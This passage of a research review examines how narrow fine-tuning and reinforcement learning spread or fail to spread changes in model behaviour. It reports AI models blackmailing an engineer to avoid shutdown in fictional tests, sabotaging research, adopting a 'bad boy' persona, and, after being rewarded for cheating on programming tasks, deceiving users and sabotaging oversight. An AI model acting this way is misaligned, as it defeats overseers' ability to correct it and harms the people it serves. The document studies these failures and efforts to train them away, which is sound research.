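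These results rule out a single switch that every dataset turns on. They fit a weaker version of the persona account, in which training makes a character more likely in some contexts than in others, and different datasets strengthen different characters. Part of the correlation may instead arise because open-ended prompts, which were closer to the advice datasets, also leave more room for a harmful answer. Li, Dai and colleagues found no such correlation for insecure code.

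These effects are also hard to measure. *Position* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on odd but harmless preferences. Of the coherent answers from a model trained on unusual aesthetic tastes, 5.9% counted as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study of insecure code. However, only 918 of the aesthetic model's 1,200 answers were coherent, so the training had damaged the model more generally, and some of the "misaligned" answers may reflect this damage. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but mainly because those examples differed in length from the bad ones. When the lengths were equal, the researchers could repeatedly switch a model between aligned and misaligned behaviour. This casts some doubt on how quickly good data reverses misalignment, though Wang and colleagues used different data.

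Domingues and colleagues built a larger test to deal with such problems. Its 3,202 items cover eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. The test leaves out items from the field of the training data and measures loss of ability separately. They applied it to eight open models and 13 datasets, and for 12 of the datasets they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the effect is real. But models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in different ways. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unresolved, because each explanation is based on a different combination of data, models and training methods.

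### What retraining does to a classifier

Narrow retraining can also damage a classifier, though in a simpler way. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network to recognise both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further only on telling odd digits from even ones. As it improved at this, it became less accurate on the clothing, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

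The network might now label a boot as a sandal, but every answer is still one of its fixed labels, so a test set of labelled clothing is enough to measure the harm. A language model can forget in the same way, but it can also keep its knowledge and use it for a different purpose. The model that suggested robbing a bank had understood the question. A developer who only checked its accuracy on programming or general knowledge could easily miss the change.

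### Training that stays narrow

Alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, often has the opposite problem. In 2025, Anthropic tested AI models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, and many models did, including Claude 4. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried various kinds of training data to prevent this behavior.

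The first training set contained about 10,000 examples in which Claude faced a similar temptation and did not give in. Training on it reduced the average rate of misbehaviour in three such tests only from 22% to 15%. A language model had filtered out bad examples. Filtering with the reward model from Claude's ordinary training worked even worse, probably because that model was a poor judge of behaviour in such situations. This looks like an ordinary distribution shift, because most of Claude's alignment data at the time came from conversations in which it did not act on its own.

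The researchers then generated new examples in which Claude also explained its ethical reasons. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

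A different dataset, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude only gave advice, worked better. After training on 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model did as well on the original test as it did after training on about 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and it did better on the broader audit. This result depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

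Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well, before it learned to hold conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of these texts concerned blackmail. In related experiments, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. This training was ordinary imitation of text chosen to change what the model expects an AI to be like. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude had treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would. As support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often in one scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

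The problem persists. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Targeted training does sometimes generalize, though. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training against ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

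### Why bad code spreads and good behaviour may not

Part of the contradiction comes from different standards. Researchers call the effect of training on bad code broad if it makes a fifth of the answers to unrelated questions harmful, but they would say that alignment training had generalised poorly if it prevented misbehaviour in only a fifth of unfamiliar situations.

The data also differ in how strongly they indicate a particular character. Before the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the temptation in 78% of the tests. In similar training examples, resisting would therefore add only about 0.25 nats to the loss (−ln 0.78), compared with 4.6 for the insecure code in the villain example. A decent character would resist, but so would a model that had only learned to be careful when a scenario looks like a test. It is much harder to explain why an assistant would hand over insecure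 code without comment unless it is careless or hostile.

On this account, adding reasons should help because a narrow rule cannot predict them. A long explanation of why blackmail is wrong contains many more tokens that depend on the speaker's values than a bare refusal does. Advice on someone else's dilemma also contains many such tokens, and because it does not resemble the test, learning a rule about tests would not lower the loss.

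Earlier training can also change the result. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on different documents about the values they should have, then fine-tuned them identically. The models ended up with different values. The same demonstrations can therefore generalise differently in different models, depending partly on which explanations of them earlier training has made more likely.

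This reconciliation is an inference from separate experiments. A direct test would train the same base model on good and bad examples that are equally surprising to it, then measure how far the effects of each spread. There may also be a real asymmetry between the two, since Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task.

### Fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

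How far a change spreads may also depend on the training method. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a model with 11 billion weights on a task and then tested it with the rules changed. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, it learned to answer with compass directions and then had to answer with "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the current rules. The table shows how the model did under the changed rules, measured by the share of card problems it solved and the share of navigation steps it got right.

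| | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, shown as pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, shown as pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Fine-tuning almost destroyed the model's ability to navigate under the new rules, probably because it kept answering with compass directions. More varied training data might have prevented this, as it did for the image generator that had learned fixed colours, but Chu and colleagues trained on only one set of rules. The model also needed some fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, to keep its answers in a format the checking program could read. Such light tuning is useful for teaching a format, as it was for Vision Banana.

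Shenfeld and colleagues looked at what models lose. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same level of success on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning reduced them substantially. The two losses look similar:

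$$L_{\text{fine-tuning}}=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log\pi(y|x)\big]$$

$$L_{\text{reinforcement}}=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[A(x,y)\log\pi(y|x)\big]$$

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x, and A is the weight, such as +0.75 for a correct attempt. In reinforcement learning the model generates the answers itself, so training can only strengthen answers that it already gives sometimes. Demonstrations can be very different from anything the model would have written.

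In the odd-and-even digit task, the network named a digit, and any even digit counted as right for a picture of an even digit. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network starts with 60% on "4", 20% on "0" and 20% on odd digits. Reinforcement learning might lower the odd digits to 2% and leave "4" three times as likely as "0". Fine-tuning on demonstrations that label every even digit "0" might give 97% for "0", 1% for "4" and 2% for odd digits. Both networks would be right 98% of the time on this picture, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original would be about 0.3 nats after reinforcement learning and 2.6 after fine-tuning.

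Shenfeld and colleagues found that this divergence, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a network forgot, explaining 96% of the variation in the digit experiments and 71% with language models. They then worked out which labels would solve the digit task with the smallest possible divergence. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on answers from a network trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning itself. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore comes mostly from which answers the model trains on, and only indirectly from the training method.

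Later work gives more support to the point about data than to the law relating divergence to forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two across its models and datasets, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. It also confirmed that fine-tuning on answers produced by reinforcement learning reduces forgetting. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) likewise attributes the gap in generalisation largely to data, and tries to close it by filtering the demonstrations. It notes that fine-tuning small models on a stronger model's answers sometimes beats reinforcement learning at reasoning.

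Reinforcement learning with a bad reward can also damage a model's character. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong advice or insecure code. The model became broadly misaligned, even though the grader gave only a single score for each answer. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona. The effect was stronger in a version without safety training, perhaps because reinforcement learning starts from what a model already tends to write. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for cheating on real programming tasks, it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it deceived users more often and was more likely to sabotage oversight.
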